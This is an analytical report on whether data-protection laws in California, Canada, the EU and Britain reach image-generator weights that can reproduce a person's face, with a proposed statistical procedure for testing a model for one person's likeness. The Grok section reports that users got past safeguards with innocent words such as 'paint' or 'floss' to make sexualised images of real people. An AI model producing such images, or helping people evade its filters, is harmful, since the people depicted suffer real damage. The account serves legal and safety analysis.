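Suppose a cellist in San Diego types her name into the generator the violinist used and also gets her own face on a beach. Under the CCPA, she can have a company delete personal information that it collected from her. That right excludes much of an image model's training data, because a developer that scrapes the web gets most of her pictures from newspapers, orchestras and other people's pages. The right is more useful against a social network that trained a model on photographs she uploaded.

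Her other rights are broader, since she can ask what personal information the company has collected about her, whoever supplied it, and have inaccurate information corrected. But all of these rights apply only if the company holds personal information, and the CCPA's definition of that term excludes publicly available information. The exclusion covers government records and information that a company reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media have lawfully made public.

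The cellist's press portraits clearly fall within this exclusion. If the generator learned her face only from them, the company can argue that what the weights retain is not personal information. Photographs she shared only with friends, and that somebody else leaked, would be treated differently. California therefore reverses the European result for celebrities. The film actor with 8,000 captioned pictures had one of the clearest claims under the EDPB's test, but in California the company could answer that almost everything its model learned about his face was already public.

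The earlier version of the bill would have removed most of this defence. It did not count information scraped in bulk from websites as publicly available, and developers usually gather training pictures that way. The enacted version has a much narrower limit. According to the National Law Review, companies cannot treat biometric information as publicly available if they collected it without the person's knowledge.

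That limit rarely helps against an image generator. Under the CCPA, images of a face can be biometric information, but only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to establish someone's identity, which ordinary training does not do. A developer that used face recognition to sort its training pictures by person would be in a weaker position, because it would have identified people from their faces.

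It is less clear how the exclusion applies to an invented scene. The cellist never went to that beach, so nobody could have made public the information that she was there. She could argue that the generator is capable of outputting personal information about her even if every training picture was public. The company would answer that the only real information in the picture is her appearance. Francis and colleagues found the amendment ambiguous on how the CCPA's existing rights apply to generative AI, and this dispute is one example.

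If the company refuses her request, the cellist cannot sue under the CCPA, which allows individual lawsuits only over certain data breaches. She can complain to the California Privacy Protection Agency or the state's attorney general, who enforce the act.

### Canada's finding on Grok

Canada's case began with xAI's chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced a button that let X users edit pictures on the platform, including those other people had posted. Some users soon discovered that innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss" got past the safeguards and made Grok produce sexualised pictures of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about three million such pictures in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children.

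Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened an investigation on 15 January 2026 into whether X Corp. and X.AI LLC had complied with the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for businesses. His office published the result on 11 June in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Dufresne did not determine how many pictures there were, but found that both companies had broken the law.

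PIPEDA defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". Dufresne held that this includes a generated picture of a real person, even if the scene never happened and the body is invented, because the picture appears to be about that person. This matches the French CNIL's view of false outputs.

X and xAI argued that they were not responsible because the user who enters a prompt collects and uses the information, and does so for personal or artistic purposes that PIPEDA does not cover. Dufresne rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business, and their own privacy policies stated that they collected what users typed and uploaded. His position is stricter than the CNIL's, which makes the user responsible for personal data that a generator merely derives from the prompt.

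The companies therefore needed consent from the people depicted, and Dufresne required it to be express. Three reasons supported this, and under the office's guidelines any one of them can be enough:

- Sexualised pictures are sensitive information.
- People who post a holiday photograph do not expect a stranger to turn it into such a picture.
- The pictures can cause serious harm, such as blackmail or the loss of a job.

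X and xAI had no procedure for obtaining consent. Dufresne accepted that checking for consent might be impractical on a large social network, but held that companies cannot use a difficulty created by their own design choices as an excuse.

PIPEDA also limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Dufresne accepted that offering an image generator is a legitimate business, but found that the harm from non-consensual sexualised pictures clearly outweighed the benefits. He also found that better safeguards before the launch could have prevented much of that harm. xAI's risk assessment had rated the occasional production of such pictures a low risk. After the scandal broke, the companies took more than ten days to introduce their main technical restrictions. X later reported that violations had fallen by about half, but the starting total was unclear.

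### How far the Canadian finding reaches the weights

The Canadian finding is of little help in deciding whether a model stores a likeness. Most of the pictures that caused the scandal were made from photographs that users supplied or found on X, as Privacy International also describes in *Collateral Damage*. In those cases the face came from the photograph, as with any reference image. xAI had improved Grok's ability to work from photographs in July 2025 by switching to a model that kept faces closer to the source picture. The Canadian analysis therefore concerns prompts, uploaded pictures and outputs, and does not address whether Grok's weights contain information about anyone.

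Since March 2025, users had also been able to ask Grok's public account on X for a picture using only a text description, so some sexualised pictures of celebrities may have relied on a likeness in the weights. The investigation did not separate these from the edited photographs and did not need to, because the output was personal information in either case.

Parts of the reasoning also apply to a generator that draws someone from a name. If a violinist in Montreal typed her name and got a picture of herself on a beach, the picture would be her personal information, and the company that built and hosts the generator would be accountable for it. The argument that the user supplied the information would be even weaker, since she supplied only a name. It is less certain whether the company would need her express consent. A picture of her clothed on a beach is neither sensitive nor obviously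 harmful, although she might not expect a company to use her concert photographs to make it. Dufresne deliberately limited the investigation to sexualised pictures.

The remedies did not touch the weights either. Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine, the image tool, until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, arguing that new restrictions made this unnecessary. They did agree to the other recommendations:

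- an annual audit by an independent third party,
- regular monitoring for sexualised pictures that get past the safeguards,
- a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with new products,
- progress reports on clearer warnings to users and better ways to report abuse.

They also promised quarterly reports with statistics. They had already introduced restrictions, including limits on free accounts and filters that detect requests to remove clothing. These measures operate outside the model, so they did not require changing its weights.

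Dufresne classified the complaint as well-founded but not resolved, because the companies had not yet shown that the safeguards were effective. According to The American Bazaar's *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over deepfake images* (2026), the commissioner cannot impose fines or force a company to change its practices. The finding may still influence how developers design their products. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads it as a warning that developers can be accountable for foreseeable harmful uses of personal information.

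### British and Irish investigations

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened formal investigations into X and xAI on 3 February 2026. They cover how the companies processed personal data in connection with Grok and the system's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos (ICO, 2026). *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) mentioned the investigations in October but reported no finding. It is unclear whether any finding will deal with the model itself or, like the Canadian regulator's, only with the data that went into it and the output it produced.

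Ofcom, the communications regulator, is separately investigating X under the Online Safety Act. That law concerns how platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, so a finding against X would not decide what counts as personal data. Ofcom can impose heavier penalties than the Canadian commissioner. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a service. Ofcom (2026) published an update on the case in October.

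Ireland's Data Protection Commission also opened an inquiry into the sexualised pictures. The regulator's decision would apply the GDPR, because Ireland is in the EU and X has its European headquarters there. The decision could be more informative about model weights than the British cases, especially as the same regulator asked the EDPB for its 2024 opinion on AI models. A narrow decision about safeguards is just as possible, because users again supplied most of the photographs.

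The Irish authority has since asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which cited POLITICO. The request may keep people's information out of future models, but it does not settle what has to happen to any model that X has already trained on such information.

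### The British view of models

Britain kept the GDPR's definition of personal data in its own law after it left the EU. In its general guidance on AI, which is older than the current image generators, the ICO accepts that a model can contain personal data by design, as a support vector machine does, or by accident, if an attacker can extract the data. It also acknowledges that a company may have to retrain or delete the model to correct or erase such data.

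In October 2026 the ICO went further by setting out what it expects of developers of generative models. It cited the growing number of reports that people can extract training data from models as one reason for concern. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists "models and personal data" among its five topics and concludes that British and EU guidance broadly agree but differ in practical detail, in the documents companies must keep, and on sensitive categories of data.

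Ten companies have made or promised changes to their data protection practices in Britain. For some, these include better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ten include Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, but not xAI. Poireault does not report that any company promised to remove individuals from its weights.

Models that anyone can download pose a further problem because the developer cannot change the downloaded copies. The DRCF, a joint forum of British regulators, advised developers in *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* to consider the consequences of losing control over the later use of an open model trained on personal data before releasing it.

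### The Joint Statement of February 2026

The Grok affair also led 61 authorities to issue a joint statement on 23 February 2026, according to the ICO's *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026). The signatories include the EDPB and the authorities of Canada, Britain, Brazil and South Korea. Japan's authority and those of the United States did not sign.

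The *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), available from the EDPS, contains four principles for organisations that develop or use image generators. These organisations should prevent misuse of personal information, be open about what their systems can do, let people request the removal of harmful content, and give children extra protection. The authorities that issued the statement did not take a position on whether a model holds personal data about the people it can draw.

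The third principle is the closest to the violinist's request, but it concerns content. An organisation could follow it by quickly deleting a degrading picture of her while leaving the model able to make another. The principle may not cover her beach scene, because it applies to harmful content, and a harmless picture made without her permission might not count. The statement also creates no new rights and refers companies to national laws, which vary.

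For this reason, signing the statement does not show an authority's view of the weights, and Brazil and South Korea are not in the comparison below.

| Jurisdiction | Is the model covered? | On what ground? | What can the person demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if somebody could realistically obtain the person's data from it | The EDPB's test for anonymity | Access, objection and erasure, subject to conditions |
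| California | It can be | The CCPA's definition includes AI systems, but publicly available information is excluded | Access and correction, and deletion of information collected from the person |
| Canada | The Grok finding does not decide this | A generated picture of an identifiable person is personal information | An investigation by the commissioner, who can only recommend changes |
| United Kingdom | It can be | The ICO accepts that personal data may remain in a model by design or by accident | Access, objection and erasure, which may mean retraining |

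### Which law a person can use

Which law applies can depend on where the affected person lives or where the company does business, as well as where the developer is. The CCPA protects residents of California, so the cellist can use it but the violinist in Lyon cannot. PIPEDA applies to a foreign company that has a real and substantial connection to Canada. Dufresne found that X and xAI had such a connection because they had users, subscribers and revenue there, even though they offered their services entirely online. The law also protected Canadians who had never opened an account with either company but whose pictures appeared on the platforms.

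The GDPR can also protect people who live outside the European Union. Article 3 covers a company established in the Union, whatever the nationality or residence of the people whose data it processes. If a developer in Paris trained the generator, the cellist in San Diego could rely on the GDPR, which has no general exemption for public photographs. If the developer is in San Francisco and has no establishment in the Union, the cellist is probably limited to Californian law. The violinist can still invoke the GDPR against that company if it offers the generator to people in the Union.

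## Testing a model for one person's likeness

Whichever law the violinist relies on, somebody has to find out whether the generator can reproduce her likeness. One beach picture is a good reason to test, but the resemblance could be a coincidence, and one picture does not show how often the generator would do it again. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation call for testing but do not say how to design a test. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), from the Swedish research institute RISE, examines this gap. Until regulators explain how to test, a tester can assemble a procedure from published experiments.

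### The procedure

The tester writes the prompts before seeing any pictures. One gives only the violinist's name. A second adds her occupation, which helps if she shares the name with somebody better known. A third leaves out the name and describes her by her orchestra, instrument and home town. If the company can find her training captions, the tester uses those as prompts too, because a memorised photograph may appear only with its own caption. Small changes of wording can matter. When Alper and colleagues put "portrait of the person" before each name instead of "a picture of the person", the results hardly changed. With only "the person", the software failed to find a usable face in at least one picture for 13% of the names, compared with 3% or 4% for the other wordings.

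Next the tester generates a fixed number of pictures per prompt, each from different starting noise, and keeps them all. Alper and colleagues used four pictures per name, which is too few to learn much about any one person. A hundred is a more sensible minimum. The tester counts pictures without a detectable face separately.

A face-recognition system then converts each face into a list of numbers, scaled so that the squares add up to 1. The face-match score of two faces *a* and *b* is

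s(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ

which is 1 for identical lists and usually near 0 for unrelated people. The tester compares every generated face with several photographs that are certainly of the violinist and averages the scores. Taking the best score instead would give chance more opportunities, so the threshold has to come from the same calculation.

To set the threshold, the tester scores many pairs of pictures of different people and picks the score that only a small share of pairs, say 1%, exceed. This share is the false-match rate. Copying a threshold from earlier work is risky because scores depend on how the software crops the pictures. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) reports that thresholds meant to let through 1% of different-person pairs let through 0.79% to 2.04% on tightly cropped faces and 2.32% to 5.36% on whole images. Whole images of different people score higher because they share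 backgrounds and framing. For one system, MobileFace, the threshold had to rise from 0.288 to 0.402.

Four kinds of control show what the scores mean:

- Invented names, with the same occupation as hers. They show how often the generator draws a face like hers without knowing the name.
- Real people with no pictures in the training set. They show how often it gets somebody's face right by luck.
- Look-alikes, meaning women of her age and general appearance. If pictures made from her name match them as often as they match her, the generator is drawing a type of face.
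- A celebrity whom the model certainly draws. If the system misses him too, the test is not working.

*FaceKit* (2026) presents a toolkit that generates facial pictures of patients with rare diseases. The look-alike problem is extreme here because children with the same syndrome resemble each other. As a baseline, the paper measures how often real photographs kept out of training match the training patients. The generated pictures did not match those patients more often than this baseline.

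Finally, a company that still has its training set searches it for the violinist's pictures, using every spelling of her name and any stage name, and checks whether the faces in the results are hers.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The tester has set the threshold for a false-match rate of about 1%.

| Prompt | Compared with | Comparisons | Matches | Rate |
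|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her name | Her photographs | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| Her name and "violinist" | Her photographs | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| Description without her name | Her photographs | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 20 invented names and "violinist" | Her photographs | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 10 people absent from the training set | Their own photographs | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Her name | Photographs of 10 look-alikes | 1,000 | 21 | 2.1% |
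| A famous actor's name | His photographs | 100 | 80 | 80% |

With a false-match rate of 1.2%, chance alone would produce about one match in 100 pictures. Fewer than one in a billion such tests would produce 14 or more matches by chance, so the generator has learned something about her. The result for the description is inconclusive, because chance produces at least two matches in about a third of such tests. The thousand control pictures come from only 20 names, so the tester should also check that no single name supplied most of the 12 matches.

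A different hundred pictures would give a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result, and a common formula for it (Wilson's) is

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of pictures and *z* = 1.96. For 14 matches in 100, the interval runs from 8.5% to 22%.

The observed rate also mixes real likenesses with the system's errors. If the generator draws her in a share *s* of the pictures, the system recognises a true likeness with probability *r*, and the false-match rate is *f*, then the observed rate is

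p = r·s + f·(1 − s), so s = (p − f) / (r − f)

Taking *r* as 0.8 from the actor and *f* as 0.012 from the invented names gives 16%. The correction is rough because the system may not recognise her as well as it recognises the actor.

False matches are most misleading when the model rarely reproduces the person's likeness. If the company had copied a threshold with an actual false-match rate of 5%, a woman whose likeness the model had never learned would typically get five matches in 100 images. Without the controls, the company could mistake those matches for evidence that the model had weakly learned her likeness.

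### What a result of zero excludes

If the test finds no match in *n* pictures, the highest true rate that still fits the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of 100 test pictures shows the person, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 pictures, that limit falls to about 0.3%. Suppose the generator draws the violinist once in every 200 attempts on average. A test with 100 pictures would miss this 61% of the time, and a test with 1,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time. Even if none of 1,000 pictures shows her, the true rate could be high enough to produce about 30 pictures of her if users typed her name 10,000 times.

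These bounds assume that the system recognises every true likeness. If it recognises half, they double to 6% and 0.6%. With a false-match rate of 1%, a thousand pictures should contain about ten accidental matches, so zero matches suggests that the tester used the wrong photographs or that the generator is drawing a very different kind of face. To make zero matches informative, the tester has to use a stricter threshold, which misses more real likenesses.

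A result of zero also applies only to the prompts tested. The model might still reproduce a memorised portrait only when given its original caption, and someone with the weights might be able to extract the likeness by other means.

### Detection limits and validation

If a test fails to find a person in a model, the person may be absent or the test may have been too weak. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to treat such a result as a measurement and to state its detection limit (the smallest effect the test would reliably detect), its bias and its uncertainty.

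In the worked example, a test on 1,000 training records wrongly flags one record in a thousand on average. If the model reveals nothing, one flag is likely by chance. Three or more would occur in 8% of tests and four or more in 1.9%, so a finding at the usual 5% level requires at least four flags. If the test catches every exposed record, about 0.67% of the records must be exposed for it to have a 95% chance of reaching four flags. That share rises to 1.35% if the test catches half of the exposed records, and to 6.8% if it catches a tenth.

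The same arithmetic applies to pictures generated from one person's name, with matches in place of flags. The table gives the limits that Brännvall and colleagues calculated for a test that catches everything.

| Items tested | False-positive rate | Hits needed | Smallest share reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 16 | 1.31% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.30% |
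| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16 | 0.13% |

The table's figures also hold only if the tester knows the false-positive rate exactly. If the tester estimates it from 1,000 controls and the test flags one of them, the threshold rises from four hits to seven and the limit rises from 0.67% to 1.2%.

A tester cannot calculate how many true likenesses a test catches and has to measure this on cases with a known answer. Laboratories do the same with screening methods for drug residues in farm animals, which under EU rules may wrongly pass at most 5% of samples that exceed the limit. Brännvall and colleagues describe how the developers of Anonymeter, a privacy-testing tool for synthetic data, planted copies of real records in datasets and checked whether the reported risk rose with the number of copies. On two of the datasets, the risk did not rise this way for one of the tool's three attacks.

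A company could validate a likeness test in a similar way by fine-tuning a copy of its generator on consenting volunteers, some with many pictures and some with few. People who know the volunteers would judge the results, and the company would check how closely the face-match scores agreed with those judgments. The validation would still be incomplete, because a model may reproduce a face learned from five pictures in fine-tuning differently from one learned from 400 pictures among billions.

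Brännvall and colleagues also want the report of a test to state what attacker the testers assumed, the protocol they fixed in advance, the results for the most vulnerable people, and what should trigger a new test. Someone independent of the decision to release the model should run the test. Where a limit applies, they suggest comparing it with the upper end of the confidence interval, which for the violinist is 22% rather than 14%. How low the figure must be to count as "insignificant" is a legal question.

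### Substitutes for a comparison model

No company will retrain a large generator for one request, so testers have to approximate the comparison in the European test. The easiest substitute for a model trained without the person's data is to prompt the existing model with invented names.

A company can get a better substitute if, before training, it sets aside all the pictures of some randomly chosen people. It can then prompt the finished model for those people and for similar people whose pictures it used in training. Brännvall and colleagues consider setting aside random records a practical way to approximate the legal comparison. However, the result describes the two groups, and it supports a conclusion about the violinist only to the extent that she resembles the people in them.

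Look-alikes also allow a ranking test. Staufer (2025) developed one for language models in *What Should LLMs Forget*. It compares how readily a model completes a sentence with a true fact about somebody and with false alternatives, and adjusts for what the model would say about people with similar names. The test counts the fact as learned only if the true version ranks first. For a face, the tester would rank the violinist's photographs against those of 99 look-alikes by their similarity scores with the generated pictures. If hers rank first, the generated pictures resemble her more than any of the look-alikes, although poorly chosen look-alikes can make the test too easy to pass.

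Choosing the published item at random gives firmer proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that if somebody picks an item at random from N candidates before publishing it, and tests whether the model later ranks that item among its top *k*, the probability of wrongly concluding that the model was trained on it is at most k/N. An agency could publish portraits of an invented person whose face it had drawn at random from 100 synthetic ones. A generator that had not learned from the portraits would have at most a 1% chance of ranking that face first for the invented name. Such a ranking would show that the model had learned from the portraits, but it would prove nothing about the violinist.

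### Membership inference

Membership inference, a method of guessing whether a particular record was in the training set, gives weak evidence to a single person who suspects that a company used her photographs.

Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, developed one of the newest methods. It adds noise to a photograph and has the model estimate that noise with the real caption and with other captions. If *r* is the error with the real caption, and *δ* is the change in the estimate when another caption replaces it, the method calculates

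v = ⟨r, δ⟩ / ‖δ‖

A negative value means that a small step towards the other caption's estimate would reduce the error. Such a step helps less with the pictures and captions the model was trained on, because training has already fitted the model to them.

Cha and colleagues measured success as the probability that a random training picture scores higher than a random other picture, so 0.5 is chance. Their method reached between 0.88 and 0.98 on fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion XL, but 0.602 on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closer to the violinist's case. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of other pictures, it flagged 10.1% of training pictures, so a training picture was only about twice as likely to be flagged. If the violinist had thought a picture was as likely as not to be in the training data, a flag would raise that probability to 67%, or to 18% if she had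 put it at 10%.

The method also requires access to the model's noise estimates, which commercial services do not offer. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, used only finished pictures. They generated pictures from a reworded version of a photograph's caption and checked whether the results still resembled the photograph, as they tend to if the model trained on it. They reported about 0.66 on four versions of Stable Diffusion, though Cha and colleagues measured 0.571 for the same method on version 1.5. Pooling the evidence from 30 pictures raised the figure above 0.95. Pooling could help an agency that suspects a company of taking its whole archive, but it could help the violinist only if the company had used most of the portraits she pooled.

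Zhang and colleagues object to any such method as proof, however accurate it becomes. Measuring how often it wrongly reports that a record was used again requires a comparison model, trained without that record. Testing the method on photographs taken after the training date is a poor substitute, since they differ from older ones in other ways. Publishing a work also changes the rest of the web. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still predict their text better than if they had never been published, because so many other pages discuss them. Similarly, a model may respond to one of the violinist's concert photographs as if it had trained on it, because it trained on others. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such methods often flag records that closely resemble training records, which would include other shots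 from the same concert.

An average can also hide a high risk to one person. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack identified 4% of the records in a dataset but found the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. A company that reports only the 4% could be leaving out the result that gives that person good reason to complain.

A membership test, which checks whether a photograph was in the training data, also can't settle whether the model has learned the violinist's face. A model can train on her photograph without learning her face, as the schoolteacher's three pictures probably show, or learn it from photographs other than the one she submits. Pictures the model generates from her name are better evidence of a likeness. If the question is whether the model trained on one particular photograph, Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as proof, meaning that the model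 reproduces the photograph closely enough to rule out coincidence.

### The requester's own face

To run the test, the company needs verified photographs of the violinist, which the face-recognition system turns into a template that can identify her. A person who wants a company to hold less data about her face therefore has to let it collect and create more, including a template that the GDPR protects more strictly than a photograph.

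She can avoid some of this by running the comparison herself. Open face-recognition software works on an ordinary computer, so she could generate the pictures through the public service, score them at home and send the company only the results and the prompts. The company could then repeat the prompts to see whether the same face returns, without needing her photographs. If the company does use her photographs for the test, it should delete them and the template afterwards and keep only the scores.

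Alper and colleagues developed a method that needs no photograph at all. It measures how far a name's *k* generated faces spread around their average *ē*,

δ = (1/k) · Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

and how closely that average resembles the averages for other names. A learned face should vary little and look like nobody else's. For the better-known half of the people, on Stable Diffusion XL, the two measures together distinguished real names from invented ones 90% of the time. For the less-known half the figure was 70%, and people with little fame are the ones most likely to want privacy from the test itself. Alper and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone, and note that someone could misuse it to find people whom a model can depict.

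The controls and the training-set search involve other people's faces. For the controls, the company can use consenting volunteers as look-alikes. For the search, it should start with captions and compare faces only in the pictures they turn up, because searching the whole set by face would mean making face templates of everyone in it. Starting with captions will miss unlabelled pictures.

### Errors that differ between groups

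A threshold that works on average can fail for the requester's demographic group. The US standards agency NIST tests hundreds of face-recognition algorithms, and its *FRTE Demographics* compares their error rates by age, sex and region of birth, in tables last updated in March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold for an overall false-match rate of 0.003%, then measures the rate within each group. False-match rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, partly because developers train on too few faces from some groups. Missed matches depend more on picture quality. Poor lighting of dark skin can cause them, for example, and a generator can easily reproduce that lighting in a dim concert scene.

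British figures show how large the differences can be. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested the algorithm that police used to search the Police National Database. At one of the lower thresholds, searches for people not in the database wrongly returned somebody for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects (Quinn, *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*). These rates come from searches of a large database, so they do not carry over to comparisons with one woman's photographs, but a hundredfold difference is too large to ignore. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not know about the bias until late November, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory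 facial recognition technology report* (2025).

Alper and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked people to rate how much generated faces resembled the real ones. The correlation between these ratings and the face-match scores was 0.74 for white people, 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people. It was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women.

False matches and missed matches can both harm the requester. If the system mistakes Black women for one another more often than the threshold assumes, a Black violinist may get a positive result from strangers' faces, and the company will find the same matches among its controls and dismiss her complaint. If the system misses true likenesses of her, the test will find no likeness even though the model draws her well. The tester should choose controls of her sex, age group and ethnic background, set the threshold on them, and use a current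 algorithm. Slides by Grother, who works on NIST's tests, show broad gains in accuracy between 2017 and 2026 and list the use of old algorithms as a risk. People who know her should also look at a sample of the pictures, without being told which came from her name and which from the controls.

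## Consent, legal basis and the duty to erase

If a test finds that the generator draws the violinist from her name far more often than chance would explain, and the weights therefore hold personal data about her, the company needs a legal basis for the weights as well as for the training. If the weights are anonymous, it still needed a legal basis to train on her photographs. Her rights differ between the two cases only with respect to the weights.

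| Where her face appears | If the weights hold data about her | If the weights are anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | Access, objection and erasure | The same |
| Weights | Access to what testing finds, objection, and erasure or a substitute for it | No data protection rights |
| Prompts and uploaded pictures of her | Access, objection and erasure | The same |
| Finished pictures that the company keeps | Access, objection and erasure | The same |

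### Why developers rely on legitimate interests

Consent is one of the six legal bases listed in Article 6 of the GDPR. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB concluded that consent would most probably not work for scraped training data. A developer that gathers pictures from other people's websites has no relationship with the people shown and usually cannot identify them to ask for consent. Someone who posts a photograph on an open page has not thereby agreed to AI training, even if the site has no robots.txt file telling automated collectors what to leave alone.

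Private developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this legal basis, which it adopted in final form on 10 November, warn companies against choosing this basis automatically because it seems less demanding. A company has to show, before it starts, that it meets three conditions:

- It or somebody else has a legitimate interest.
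- It needs the personal data to pursue that interest.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

The first condition is easy to meet. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and selling an image generator can qualify. If a developer does not yet know what people will use a general model for, the web-scraping draft recommends that the developer at least state its objective, such as whether it is commercial or scientific.

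The second condition, that the company has no equally effective method that intrudes less on people, is harder to meet for an image model. A generator has to be trained on many faces to draw faces, but it does not need their names. The developer could replace "the violinist" and her name in a caption with "a woman playing the violin". The model would still learn about violins and faces, but her name would no longer lead to her face. The draft lists pseudonymised data as a possible less intrusive method and suggests using placeholders for direct identifiers during training. It does not discuss picture captions, but the same reasoning fits them well. Customer demand for pictures of heads of state and film stars may justify keeping some famous names in the captions, but it is hard to see how it justifies keeping hers.

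### Weighing a person's interest in their face

The third condition requires the company to weigh its interests against those of the people in the pictures. The EDPB counts deepfakes, which may also affect a person's dignity, among the possible harms. It also counts the difficulty of reversing the training, since a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a finished model. This difficulty weighs against the company because it makes the original decision to train more serious, even though companies often use it as an excuse for refusing erasure.

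People's reasonable expectations also matter. The EDPB thinks people who upload pictures to an open platform that warns its users about scraping can expect developers to use them, but not if the platform blocks scrapers and says that it does not allow AI training. The result would differ among the violinist's photographs, because she published some portraits on her own website to attract attention, while a concertgoer may have posted others on a network that only members can see. The draft suggests excluding material behind a login from the collection.

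The draft gives two examples of the balancing test. An organisation that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and takes no extra measures to protect the recordings or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. An organisation may generally meet the test when it trains a text generator only on material that people have clearly made public themselves, limits memorisation, restricts harmful output, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. A face is closer to a voice than to text, because an imitation of either can pass for the person. An image developer that scraped named portraits and took no protective measures would therefore probably fail the test too.

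It can improve its position with safeguards, but measures that the law already requires do not count. Answering the violinist's erasure request on time therefore adds nothing to the company's side. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB listed measures that could:

- waiting for a reasonable period between collecting the pictures and training on them, so that people can object,
- letting anyone opt out without giving a reason,
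- erasing data even when none of the legal grounds for erasure applies,
- accepting claims that the model has memorised somebody, together with instructions for reproducing the result.

The violinist's prompts and face-match scores are the kind of evidence that the last measure invites.

The web-scraping guidelines could still change. Comments closed on 30 October, according to Rijo's *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (2026), and the privacy group EPIC asked the EDPB to go further. EU lawmakers may also intervene. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the member states' governments want a new Article 88 bis in the GDPR, which would state that AI developers and operators can process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests. Developers already claim this basis, but its validity has been disputed. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the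 governments' plan "digital expropriation". The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The most detailed court decision on the balance so far concerned social media. In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on content that adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, including profile pictures, photographs and videos. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sought an injunction from the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, which refused it on 23 May.

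The court accepted Meta's interest in building an assistant that was adapted to regional customs and could produce text, pictures and sound. It also accepted that Meta needed the posts. The association had suggested using anonymised or synthetic data, or only users' conversations with the AI, but the court found no reliable alternative.

In the balancing test, the court gave weight to the posts already being public and findable through search engines. It acknowledged that the model might memorise personal data and that Meta could later delete that data only to a limited extent. It weighed this against Meta's safeguards. Meta had removed some identifying details from the data and had given users about six weeks to object or make their posts private. Meta also told the court that it would exclude objectors' data from future training, so that the information would gradually fade.

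The judges held that users had to expect AI training only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, the date Meta had first planned to start. For older posts, they considered the chance to object sufficient. The Hamburg data protection authority would have set the date at 27 May 2025, and confirmed at the hearing that its view also covered pictures.

The weakest part of the ruling concerns people who appear in other people's posts. If a friend posts a picture of the violinist, only the friend can object or make it private. If her orchestra posts it from an institutional account, nobody can object. The court recognised both gaps but considered the intrusion slight, partly because a detail that occurs only once is likely to get lost in a large model. That is probably true of a schoolteacher with three ordinary photographs. The argument is weaker for somebody with an unusual picture, because Imagen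 reproduced three photographs that each occurred only once in its training set. A professional musician may also appear in dozens of pictures posted by concert halls and festivals, and a model could learn her likeness from them without her having any chance to object.

Other parts of the Cologne court's reasoning limit how far a company that trained an image generator on pictures from the open web can rely on the ruling. The court left out harm from what people might later do with the AI, because it was not yet foreseeable and victims could sue separately, but the draft guidelines include deepfakes in the balance. The court also said that web scraping would intrude much more on people's rights, because safeguards like Meta's would not work there, and that the industry's habit of scraping does not determine what people can legitimately expect.

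The proceedings were urgent, so the court examined the law and the facts only summarily and could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The Hamburg authority then dropped its plan for urgent action against Meta (Moos, 2025). In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig refused a similar injunction only because it saw no urgency.

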